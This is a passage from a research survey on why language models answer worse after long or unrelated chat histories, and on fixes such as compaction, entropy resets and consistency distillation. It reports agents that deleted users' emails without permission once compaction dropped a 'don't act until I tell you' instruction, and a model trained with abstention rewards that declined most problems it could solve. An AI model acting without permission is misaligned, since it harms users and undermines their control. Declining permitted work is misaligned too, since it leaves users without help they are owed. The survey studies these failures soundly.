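The scoring contributes to these losses because a model that switched once failed the question and could not switch back. If it resisted each wrong option 90% of the time, it would resist all three only 73% of the time. Regardless of the scoring, a run of wrong suggestions tests resistance to misleading advice.

### The same problem inside a travel chat

In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models 800 travel problems, such as calculating a group's train fare, both alone and at the end of a chat with a travel assistant. The chats contained no mistakes or bad advice. Both versions of each problem used the same data, but in the chat the data came from earlier searches. All eight models did worse in the chat.

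In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, and the instructions give sunset as 19:57. When the question is asked alone, the model works through the timetable and correctly picks the 17:59. In the chat, it wrongly gives sunset as 21:20 and picks the 19:59, which arrives at 21:27, too late even for that sunset time.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Adding a few turns to the standalone problem lowered scores, and merging the chat into one message raised them. Removing the descriptions of search tools often raised scores too. When the standalone problem included instructions to act as a travel assistant, about half of the models scored lower.

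Replies were also much shorter in the chat, even without an instruction to be brief. In the chat, the models often gave an answer first and then justified it, while on the standalone problem they usually worked through the steps before answering. These tests didn't include models that reason separately before they reply, which might avoid this failure.

### Which causes could apply to unrelated turns

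The largest losses occur when the model needs information from earlier turns. A self-contained question about the Suez Canal doesn't require the model to guess at missing details or keep a running total. Laban and colleagues expect the worst results on tasks where each new message changes the whole solution. They call turns that can be graded separately "episodic" and argue that tests made of such turns overestimate how well models handle conversation. Their account suggests that a question after a benign digression should be one of the easier cases.

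Rewording also can't cause a drop in accuracy if the question is identical in the long chat and the fresh one. Real users may shorten a question late in a chat, though, which could bring back some of the loss that Handa and Azad measured.

Models can still copy from earlier answers after the subject changes, but only in a weaker form. An unrelated history contains no earlier answer to the target question, but it may contain a similar one, such as the year the Panama Canal opened, or a pattern of wrong answers. Planted errors on unrelated trivia made small models less accurate, though ordinary mistakes had little effect.

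After an unrelated conversation, a model can also misjudge what the user wants. It may treat a new question as part of the old task, or keep asking for more information because it has already done so several times. It may then fail to answer the question rather than answer it incorrectly.

The shift towards short, conversational replies is the effect most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on what the earlier turns were about. Similarly, Rodionov and colleagues found that a single unrelated problem cut the length of models' reasoning by more than half. The shift should matter most for questions that take several steps to answer, and very little for questions about a date that the model can reliably recall.

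## Removing or condensing the history without retraining

If earlier conversation makes an answer less accurate, the simplest remedy is to remove that conversation. A user who asks the question in a new chat gets the accuracy the model has without any history. But the model also loses anything the user still wants it to know. Suppose a user mentioned a peanut allergy ten turns ago and now asks for a snack to take on a hike. The request makes sense on its own, but without the earlier message the model might suggest a snack that contains peanuts.

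Developers can also remove only part of the history:

| What the developer does | What the model receives with the new question | The allergy from ten turns ago |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | Nothing | Lost |
| Keeps only the last exchange | The previous message and reply | Lost |
| Deletes the model's replies | All the user's messages | Kept |
| Cuts each reply to one sentence | All the user's messages and the short replies | Kept |
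| Summarises the whole chat | A summary of both sides | Kept if the summary includes it |

Coding agents mostly use the last method, called compaction, when a session nears the model's input limit. Adding text can also help. Researchers have done this by repeating the instructions next to the question or inserting a short reminder of the assistant's role.

### Real chats with less history

Huang and colleagues tested the first four methods on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges. Four models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, answered every message after the first, once with the full history and once with each reduced version. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better. Its verdicts on quality matched one researcher's in 74 of 80 cases.

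Shortening each of the model's earlier replies to one sentence gave about the same quality as the full history, or better, for three of the four models, and so did keeping only the last exchange. Each method used roughly an eighth of the text. Deleting the model's replies maintained quality for only one model, and deleting the whole history did so for none. But most of the messages were follow-ups, which often need the history. Deleting the replies made little difference for the 36.4% of messages that could stand alone, the category closest to a question after a benign digression.

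These results are a judge's preferences, not accuracy scores. Only one of the researchers' tests had an answer key. It used 103 maths problems whose details were revealed over several turns, and deleting the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one problem, John has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts this into 4-foot logs, gets five planks from each and sells them for $1.20 apiece. When the small model Qwen3-4B had been told only the height, it invented a diameter of 10 inches and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It kept using this volume over the next four turns and arrived at 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it correctly calculated 16 logs, 80 planks and $96.

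The invented diameter should have cancelled out, because John needs only the length of the tree. The error came from miscalculating the volume, which should have been 43.6 and wasn't needed to solve the problem. With its earlier replies in the input, the model kept building on that calculation after the user had supplied everything it needed.

A judge model found harmful carryover from earlier replies in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies to real users. Huang and colleagues took 96 of these cases, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge then found no carryover. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies matters, not their length. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because the unrelated text contained nothing to carry over.

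### A filter for the model's replies

Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, for each new message, whether the full history would give a better reply than the user's messages alone. It uses the position in the chat, the length of the history, the type of message and embeddings of the text. The filter then calculates

score = P(full history gives a better reply) − λ × (length of earlier replies / average length)

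and keeps the model's replies if the score reaches a threshold. A higher λ puts more weight on saving tokens.

One setting retained over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. In a test on all four models, quality was at least as good as with the full history on 88% to 93% of turns, with 38% to 49% fewer tokens. But turns where the filter keeps the replies presumably count as matches automatically. If so, the failure rate on turns where it removed them is higher than the overall 7% to 12%.

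The classifier is a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.61. Always keeping the replies would get the same score if the full history did better on 44% of turns. Much of the saving may therefore be possible because keeping or removing the replies often makes little difference.

### Condensing the chat in the background

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, describe a system developed at the software company Oracle that condenses a chat while the user continues it. In its main setting, it works in four steps:

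1. For the first five turns, the model receives the full history.
2. After the fourth exchange, a second model, the condenser, rewrites all four exchanges as one user message and one reply. Its prompt contains three worked examples of when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge messages and when to drop irrelevant ones.
3. From turn 6, the model receives this condensed pair and any newer exchanges in full.
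4. Once three newer exchanges have accumulated, the condenser rewrites them together with the condensed pair. The new version comes into use at turn 9.

A simple rule, called the decider, can block a rewrite. It measures how many words recur across the model's replies, leaving out words the user introduced. If the average overlap exceeds 20% and the user's messages total more than 1,000 tokens, the system keeps the history as it is. Such chats tend to refer back to the same dense material, which a rewrite could lose.

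MT-OSC cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats. In chats of at least six turns, it cut an average of 45% on the tasks where the condenser ran. The condenser uses tokens too, but total token use still fell as chats grew longer. Across 13 models, average accuracy in these chats rose from 80% to 83%.

Singh and colleagues also added one or two distracting turns to sharded tasks in coding, maths, database queries and software commands. Some turns repeated an earlier message and others contained only a filler word such as "Um". A third kind added a remark that was related to the task but useless. For example, a user who wants the prime factors of 4567 and 7890 remarks that people enjoy making decorations with prime-factor patterns. These are the average scores over the four tasks and six models, calculated from the published results:

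| Added turns | Full history | Condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Filler words | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| Related but useless remarks | 66.6 | 73.3 |

With the full history, useless remarks lowered scores by nearly 8 points, while repeated messages and filler each lowered them by 2.5 to 3. Condensing the history raised scores by about 4 points after repeated messages or filler, similar to its gain with no added turns, and by 6.7 points after useless remarks. About 4 of those 6.7 points came from its general benefit on sharded tasks, so condensing recovered only about 3 of the nearly 8 points lost to useless remarks. It still helped with up to five useless remarks.

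The remarks were about the task rather than benign digressions from it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their chats mostly cover a single topic, so their results don't show whether condensing a chat about tax forms would make the next answer about Suez more accurate.

### What the condenser loses

An allergy mentioned in the first turn passes through the condenser twice before turn 11. If each pass had a 90% chance of keeping it, it would survive both 81% of the time.

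This kind of loss occurred on one test set, in which the user supplies a document in the first turn and then asks ten questions about it. All 13 models did worse with the condensed history, and their average rating from a judge fell from 8.67 to 8.01 out of 10. On a set that required models to remember instructions from the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.2%, although the average over all 13 models hardly changed. Without the decider, scores for describing data tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

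Dropping the oldest turns was worse than keeping the full history or using MT-OSC. On sharded software commands, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with only the last four exchanges, 61.5% with the full history and 69.2% with MT-OSC.

A summary can also present a guess as a fact. In one chat, the user says that Elvis drives west for five hours, and the model assumes a speed of 60 mph. An ordinary summary put the resulting distance of 300 miles in the user's part of the history. MT-OSC kept the distance out of that part, but its condensed reply still stated that Elvis had driven 300 miles and left out that the speed was assumed.

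### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

Condensing on a schedule rewrites chats even when nothing has gone wrong. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, instead reset a chat when the model suddenly becomes less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible:

H = − Σ P(token) × log P(token)

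The system averages H over all the tokens in a reply and compares this average with the previous reply's. If it has risen by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt. A new copy of the model answers that prompt, and the chat continues from there without the old replies.

On five kinds of sharded task, GPT-4o's average score was 75.6 with ERGO, compared with 51.4 without it and 79.2 with all the details in one message. The resets can't easily account for this gain. They happened about once every 51 messages and each task had about six, so no more than 12% of tasks included a reset. Even if every reset turned a complete failure into a perfect score, the average would rise by only 12 points, about half of the gain. The 51.4 baseline is a likely source of the rest, because Khalid and colleagues took it from Laban and colleagues instead of running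 it again.

A smaller comparison with Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that the timing of resets matters. On software commands, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets every five messages and 4.5 for resets at random. The entropy method also used fewer resets. But each test had only 50 questions.

### Confident errors after a digression

A confident error would probably not trigger an entropy-based reset, because entropy depends on how probability is spread over the possible answers, not on which answer is correct. For example, a model asked when the Suez Canal opened might give 97% probability to 1869, the correct year, in a fresh chat, and 97% to 1914, the year the Panama Canal opened, after a chat about Panama. The entropy can be the same in both cases.

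Even real doubt about the year might go unnoticed. Suppose the model is split evenly between 1869 and 1914 but nearly certain of every other word in a ten-token reply. If the year is one token, its entropy is 0.69, so the average over the reply is only about 0.07. The threshold for GPT-4o was a rise of 0.3. Because the rise is measured from the previous reply, a change of topic also affects it. A holiday plan can be worded in many ways, so its entropy is probably higher than that of a short factual answer. If the user then asked about Suez, the average would fall. Moving from a date to a poem could raise the average enough to trigger a reset when nothing was wrong.

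Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated text may even make a model more confident. Khalid and colleagues tested only sharded tasks, not digressions. If a reset did occur, the model would rewrite the Panama messages along with the Suez question, and the Panama Canal could end up in the new prompt.

### Measured losses of constraints

The allergy is what Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call a side constraint, something the user says that limits later answers without being the task itself. They placed such constraints in the first user message of histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived compaction. In long chats assembled from about 128 real conversations each, the average survival rate for open models was 1.1%.

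Losing an instruction during compaction also changed what models did. In another test, an agent had to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. These deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13.

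These histories were far longer than a ten-turn chat. On agent logs of 10,000 tokens, the best retention rate was about 90%. A one-line constraint among hundreds of unrelated messages is also easier to lose than one that is part of the user's current work.

In real coding sessions, the losses were smaller but varied by type of constraint. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and found that the next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent should leave alone. A peanut allergy is more like these limits than like a requirement for what to build, because a recipe that includes peanuts can still look complete.

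Such losses can occur without lowering task scores. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction happened early or late. But in one set of programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but those files did not contain the rules.

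Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any constraint to a list, which the system attaches to the compacted history. In the long chats, this preserved 90.3% of constraints. On two-option questions that tested whether a model followed the constraints, accuracy rose from 53.9%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

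But such a list could keep constraints after they stop applying. The small model adds entries but doesn't remove them, and the researchers tested only constraints that still applied. After a change of subject, the list would need to keep the peanut allergy but drop old task rules, such as the XML format for drone logs in *MemTrapBench*.

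## Training models to drop what no longer applies

Developers could train the model to judge which parts of the history still apply to a new question, instead of keeping a list of constraints outside the chat. Several methods published since late 2025 move toward this by training a model to answer as well at the end of a conversation as it does in a single message. Nearly all of them use sharded tasks, so they mostly teach a model to drop its own bad guesses rather than an old subject.

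### The goal in three parts

Let k(h, u) be the part of the history h that still applies to the question u. The goal is

P(answer | u, h) = P(answer | u, k(h, u))

To meet it, a model has to ignore an unrelated history, keep the facts and instructions that still hold, and let temporary ones lapse. Here is an invented training example of each:

- A user plans a holiday in Panama and then asks when the Suez Canal opened. The correct answer, 1869, depends only on the question.
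- A user mentions a peanut allergy, spends ten turns on a tax form and then asks for a snack to take on a hike. The correct answer depends on the question and the allergy.
- A user asks for all years in Roman numerals until an inscription is finished. Later the user says that the inscription is done and asks, for an essay, when the Suez Canal opened. The correct answer is "1869", and it depends on the question and on the message that ended the instruction. If the user had wanted one more year for the inscription, the answer would have been "MDCCCLXIX".

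In a sharded task, k(h, u) contains everything the user has said and none of the model's early guesses. A model can therefore learn to do sharded tasks well without learning to tell which of the user's messages still matter.

### Found in Conversation

Models do better when they get a whole task in one message, so a model can be trained on the answers it gives in that setting. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, built a two-stage method on this idea. They used sharded school maths problems like those of Laban and colleagues.

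The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations. While pieces of the problem are missing, each example reply is a statement that they are missing or a request for a specific detail. Once the user has supplied everything, the example reply is a correct solution that the same model wrote when given all the pieces in one message.

In the second stage, the model plays two roles. The teacher is the original model, which never changes. It sees all the pieces in one message and writes a solution. The student is the copy in training. It receives one piece per turn and writes its own replies along the way. Both then go through the teacher's solution token by token, and at each position training reduces the difference between their predictions for the next token. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q,

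D_JS(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

and D_KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p / m), summed over all possible next tokens.

In the snowball problem, for example, the teacher might give 90% to "5" and 10% to "3", while the student, after an early guess of 3 hours, gives each 50%. The divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 if they agreed and 0.69 if they had no token in common. The loss averages the divergence over the tokens of the final solution only, because the student doesn't have the whole task before then.

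The table shows percent accuracy on 103 maths problems, with ten runs of each:

| Model | One message, before training | One message, after | Sharded, before | Sharded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

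After training, the models' sharded scores were 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. These gains far exceed sampling error. The smallest model lost 7.6 points on single-message problems, while the other four lost at most 4.4. These single-message results are weak evidence about other abilities, because the problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

Some of the gain came from the model attempting an answer more often. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B made no attempt in 22.2% of conversations, even after it had every piece of the problem. After training, this fell to 3.3%. If it solved the additional problems it attempted about as often as the rest, they account for roughly half of its 27-point gain.

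For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised the sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0 when the history contained stock replies, and to 71.7 when it contained the student's own replies. Training the model on its own replies seems to matter a great deal. Telling the models to wait for all the information did not reliably help. One such instruction raised Phi-4's score by 6.7 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 13.4.

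After further fine-tuning on 45 to 201 examples, the trained models also improved on database queries and software commands. Phi-4's score on sharded commands rose from 29.9 to 89.0, above the 67.3 it had originally scored with everything in one message. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because the original model had often broken the strict output format.

One small experiment comes close to testing the third part of the goal. A simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved the problem in 69.5% of 200 conversations, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without false values. So the model could drop a value when the user explicitly withdrew it, but the simulated user never brought up anything unrelated.

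### Canonical-context distillation

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use a similar teacher and student, but here the student writes the final solution and the teacher only scores it. The "canonical context" is the original problem in one message, c. The loss is

loss = (1/T) Σ D_KL( P_student(· | h, y) ‖ P_teacher(· | c, y) )

where y is the student's solution up to a given token and the sum runs over all T tokens. With the student first, the divergence is large when the student favours something that the teacher thinks unlikely. If the student gives 50% to a token and the teacher gives it 1%, that token alone adds 0.5 × log 50, or about 2. A wrong number left over from an early guess would often fit this description.

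The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 sharded maths conversations and compared several kinds of training. The last column is an average over six kinds of task, weighted by the number of test cases:

| Training | Maths, one message | Maths, sharded | All six tasks, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 93.3 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 91.3 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
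| The same distillation with the divergence reversed | 93.3 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| Canonical-context distillation | 90.2 | 82.5 | 55.1 |

Training on maths alone raised scores across all six tasks by 32% in relative terms. Some of this transfer doesn't require distillation. On software commands, plain fine-tuning raised the score from 58.0 to 84.7, while distillation raised it to 83.7. Distillation also improved maths much less in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose sharded score rose by only 1.7 points.

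When Lin and colleagues replaced the untrained model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements, its sharded maths score rose from 65.9 to 80.6, within two points of the trained model's. Most of the training's gain on maths may therefore come from the model giving less weight to its own earlier replies.

That could be harmful if the model also stopped using replies it needed. To check, the researchers had the user ask the model for a random number early in the chat, and later for the sum of that number and the answer to the problem. The trained model scored 82.5%, the same as without the extra step. This is good evidence that it could still use its earlier replies. But the final message explicitly asked for the number, so the test doesn't show whether the model would account for an allergy mentioned earlier when the user just asks for a snack.

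In another test, the model received the whole problem along with a wrong answer, presented as its own earlier solution. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, but the trained model still scored 89.3%. When the user gave a wrong hint instead, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. The test included no correct hints, so the trained model may have learned to reject only wrong hints or to ignore all hints.

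### Rewards for correct answers and for waiting

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only correct answers encourages the model to guess even when it lacks information. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards abstention. In most of its training conversations, the user eventually supplies all the information needed, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. In the rest, the user never supplies some of that information, and replying "Abstain" earns a reward of 1.

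The data came from 1,000 maths and 1,000 coding problems. Training began with whole problems, then moved to problems split into two pieces. The number of pieces rose by one each time the recent average reward reached 80% of its starting level, up to five pieces. A small model did worse without this gradual increase.

The main measure is the model's score when a problem is split across several messages, as a percentage of its score when the whole problem is in one message. For Qwen3-8B, this percentage rose from 62.6% to 75.1% on average over four kinds of task. The share of unsolvable problems on which the model recognised that something was missing rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Fine-tuning on replies from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro left the first figure almost unchanged, at 62.7%, and raised the second to 49.0%.

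The balance between the two rewards mattered a great deal. The researchers varied the share of unsolvable conversations in the training of Qwen3-1.7B:

| Unsolvable share | Sharded score, relative to one message | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model abstained on most problems, including ones it could have solved. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems. Ignoring the history is probably easy to learn too, and a model could similarly start ignoring it most of the time, even when it is needed.

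### Single-turn answers as anchors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, combine reinforcement learning with the idea of a single-message teacher. They kept only training conversations in which the model did worse than it did with the whole task in one message. The reward for a reply is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + (1/G) × P_original(reply | whole task)^(1/length)

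The second term, the anchor, is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the original model assigns to the reply when it is given the whole task at once. G is the number of replies the model generates for each conversation. If G is 8 and the average probability is 0.8, the anchor adds 0.1, which is too little for a wrong reply to outscore a correct one.

Besides sharded problems, the researchers used conversations in which the user first states a complete problem with some wrong values and then corrects them one by one. The table shows percent accuracy on both:

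| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: sharded | Qwen2.5-7B: corrected | Qwen3-4B: sharded | Qwen3-4B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.9 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 74.0 | 69.4 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 80.3 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| Reward with anchor | 85.7 | 82.2 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

On sharded problems, models trained with the anchor scored 5 to 6 points higher than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On corrected problems it made little difference, so the ordinary reward was enough to teach the models to give up old values. The anchor alone did about as well as the full reward, so the method could be useful where there is no answer key.

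Anchored training and the abstention method had similar results. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, anchored training reached an average relative score of 74.4% on four tasks and the abstention method reached 76.4%, though the abstention method's training also included code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models still used earlier conversation when it was helpful. GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. Before training, the models followed that reply about as closely in conversations that ended in a wrong answer as in those that ended in a right one. After training, they followed it less closely in the conversations that had ended in a wrong answer, but about as closely as before in the rest. Scores for summarising very long inputs over several turns also held steady or rose.

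### Training on unrelated chats

None of these four studies trained or tested models on unrelated digressions. Lin and colleagues note that their test conversations lack some features of real ones, including irrelevant side information.

Lee and colleagues, who found that random chats lowered scores on graduate science questions, did train on such material. Their training set presents questions alone, with a hint, with a distractor, and with both. Some of the distractors are random chats. Because some questions come with useful text and others with useless text, the data cover the first two parts of the goal, but not instructions that stop applying.

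They tried fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the same with an added reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful passage while reasoning. These are the GPQA Diamond scores after random chats:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3 | 18.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.3 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
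| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.4 | 27.6 | 56.2 | 57.7 |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the largest model's score, and the researchers attribute the drop to the model losing earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of all three models, and the passage reward added one to three points. The DeepSeek model still scored below chance, so some of its gain may come from naming an option in more of its replies.

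The table has no fresh-chat scores for the trained models. Lee and colleagues write that performance also improved in clean conditions, so the models may have become better at science questions in general while the chats still lower their accuracy as much as before. The passage reward is also poorly suited to a question like the one about Suez, because an unrelated chat contains no useful passage to quote.

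### A distillation objective for all three parts

The teacher-and-student methods could cover unrelated histories with one change, which is to choose the teacher's input according to what still applies:

loss = (1/T) Σ D( P_teacher(· | u, k(h, u), y), P_student(· | u, h, y) )

D is either of the divergences above. When the history is irrelevant, k(h, u) is empty, so the student learns to match the fresh-chat answer. When the history is relevant, the teacher sees the question and all the relevant context in one message, and the student learns to match the teacher's answer. When an instruction has lapsed, the teacher's input omits it.

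Training a model to match the answer it gives in a fresh chat is a form of consistency training. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the general method, which trains the model to give the original model's response to a clean prompt on related prompts too. Earlier work applied this to prompts that hint at an answer. Here, the related prompts would be the same question asked after different conversations.

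The teacher's weights have to stay fixed during training. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), training collapsed within a few steps when the teacher shared the student's changing weights. The loss reached zero, but so did the entropy of the model's output, meaning that the model put all its probability on a single choice for each token.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound for the original distillation method that would also apply here. If the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities for complete answers is at most ε, the probabilities they assign to any set of answers, including the correct ones, differ by at most √(ε/2). In the earlier example, a history swaps the probabilities of 1869 (50%) and 1914 (40%). The divergence between the original and swapped probabilities is about 0.022, which allows a difference of up to 10.6 percentage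 points, and the actual difference is 10. Even a small divergence can therefore leave the wrong year as the most probable answer.

Training a model to match the teacher can't correct the teacher's mistakes. If the model gets a date wrong in a fresh chat, this training would make it give the same wrong date whatever conversation came before.

The hardest step is deciding what k(h, u) contains. Trainers could build conversations in which they already know what is relevant, for example by joining two unrelated chats or by adding a peanut allergy to an earlier message. Mislabelled examples could do harm. If someone marked the allergy as irrelevant, the teacher would receive only the request for a snack, and the student would learn to suggest peanuts about as often as the teacher does.

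### How a model could learn to ignore its user

If every history in the training data is irrelevant, the student can reach a loss of zero by ignoring everything before the latest message. Nothing in the data distinguishes this from good judgement. The resulting model would ignore relevant details such as the allergy, yet it would have a perfect over-carry rate in the test by Sinha and colleagues.

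Consistency training has already produced a similar result with hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four methods to train two small models to give the same answer whether or not the question came with a remark such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models were trained to do this, but they didn't learn when a hint was worth following. The effect was usually large when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, and much smaller when it came after them.

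Training data on conversation histories need to include cases in which something the user said earlier changes the target answer. Mixing correct and incorrect hints isn't enough to teach a model when to use earlier information. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes hints that pointed to a random option, and so sometimes to the right one. This keeps a model from learning to do the opposite of the hint. But the target was still the answer given without the hint, so training never rewarded using it.

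Matched conversations would provide such cases and also expose the shortcut:

| History | New question | Correct answer | If the model ignores all history | If it applies every old instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals until the inscription is done; it is done | Suez date for an essay | 1869 | Right | Wrong |
| Roman numerals until the inscription is done; it isn't | Suez date for the inscription | MDCCCLXIX | Wrong | Right |
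| Peanut allergy, then a tax form | Snack for a hike | No peanuts | Wrong | Right |
| Peanut allergy of a guest who has since gone home, then a tax form | Snack for the user's own hike | Peanuts are fine | Right, by luck | Wrong |

The conversations in each pair should be about equally long and change subject in the same way. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore the earlier conversation whenever a phrase like "switching gears" appears, or after a certain number of turns. The important fact should also appear in different places, including in the model's own replies, because the position of hints mattered so much.

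No study has established the right proportions of relevant and irrelevant histories in the training data. The abstention experiment suggests starting with a small share of irrelevant histories and tracking scores on the relevant ones as that share increases. The data also needs many follow-up questions, which are common in real chats and often depend on the history.

A trainer should report the scores for each case separately, alongside the scores from before training. If accuracy on the Suez question rises after unrelated chats but more of the suggested snacks contain peanuts, the model has learned to ignore what the user said earlier. Averaging the two scores could hide this.

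## Designing a test for errors that depend on the path of a conversation

To get such scores, an evaluator needs a test in which only the conversation history changes. Earlier experiments supply parts of this test. The NatWest researchers used real chats but published only average accuracy. Simhi and colleagues asked the same questions in different conversations but had no fresh-chat baseline, so their Markov trace can't be used to detect a loss of accuracy common to all the conversations. Gupta and colleagues' measure, tau, rises when the wording of a reply changes, even if the answer doesn't.

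### The same question in five settings

Suppose the target question is again when the Suez Canal opened. The model answers it in a fresh chat and after four kinds of history:

| Before the question | Example | Compare with | A difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Another fresh chat | Random variation |
| Unrelated real chat | A tax form, then a recipe | Fresh chat | The whole effect of a benign digression |
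| Filler of equal length | Neutral sentences split into the same number of turns | Unrelated chat | An effect of content beyond length |
| Related but harmless chat | The Panama Canal, with correct dates | Unrelated chat | An effect of similar subject matter |
| The unrelated chat in another order | The recipe, then the tax form | The original order | An effect of order |

Each question should follow a different real chat, drawn at random from logs such as WildChat. If every question followed the same chat about tax, the result would apply only to that chat. The evaluator should discard chats that contain the answer or in which the user tries to mislead the model. A history of 4,000 tokens is a reasonable starting length, since GPT-4o lost seven points at that length in the NatWest experiment. The questions should range in difficulty from famous dates to hard science, because answers the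 model is unsure of seem to change most.

The filler should be ordinary text, since long runs of spaces did unusual harm in the padding experiments. It also shouldn't contain advice on how to answer, because such advice may have raised scores in the BoolQ study. Li and colleagues matched the length of their filler by word count, but texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, so counting tokens with the tested model's tokenizer is safer.

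To change the order, the evaluator should move all the turns on one subject as a block. Otherwise a follow-up such as "and for my wife?" could end up after an unrelated recipe instead of the question it refers to.

### Keeping the final message identical

The last message should contain the instructions and the question, worded the same way in every setting. If the instructions aren't next to the question, a long history can lead to formatting failures like those that caused the 73% drop.

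Small differences in wording matter too. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long-running real conversations, changing only the heading above the earlier messages shifted a model's use of them by 10 to 14 percentage points.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had this problem in *Knowledge After Collapse*, when they tested whether models recover after accepting a user's false claim. Llama 3.2 3B then answered 8% of the questions correctly with the conversation in its input and 89% in a fresh chat. But the two prompts had different wording, and the fresh one told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge. In a later test with identical wording, the model answered 35% correctly (16 of 46) with the full conversation and 91% (42 of 46) with a neutral history. The gap was smaller but still large, though the two tests used different sets of cases, so the wording may not explain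 all of the change.

The reasoning setting also has to stay fixed within each comparison, and testing a model both with and without reasoning is worth the extra runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to unrelated questions showed no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful, whereas with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. That experiment changed the network rather than the conversation, but earlier conversation could also have an effect that appears only with reasoning on or only with it off.

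### Scoring facts, format and abstentions

Each reply needs two marks. One records whether the reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, and the other records whether the scoring program could read it. For example, if the answer is 1869, the reply "MDCCCLXIX" is correct but unreadable to the program. A person or a second model has to interpret the replies that the program can't read.

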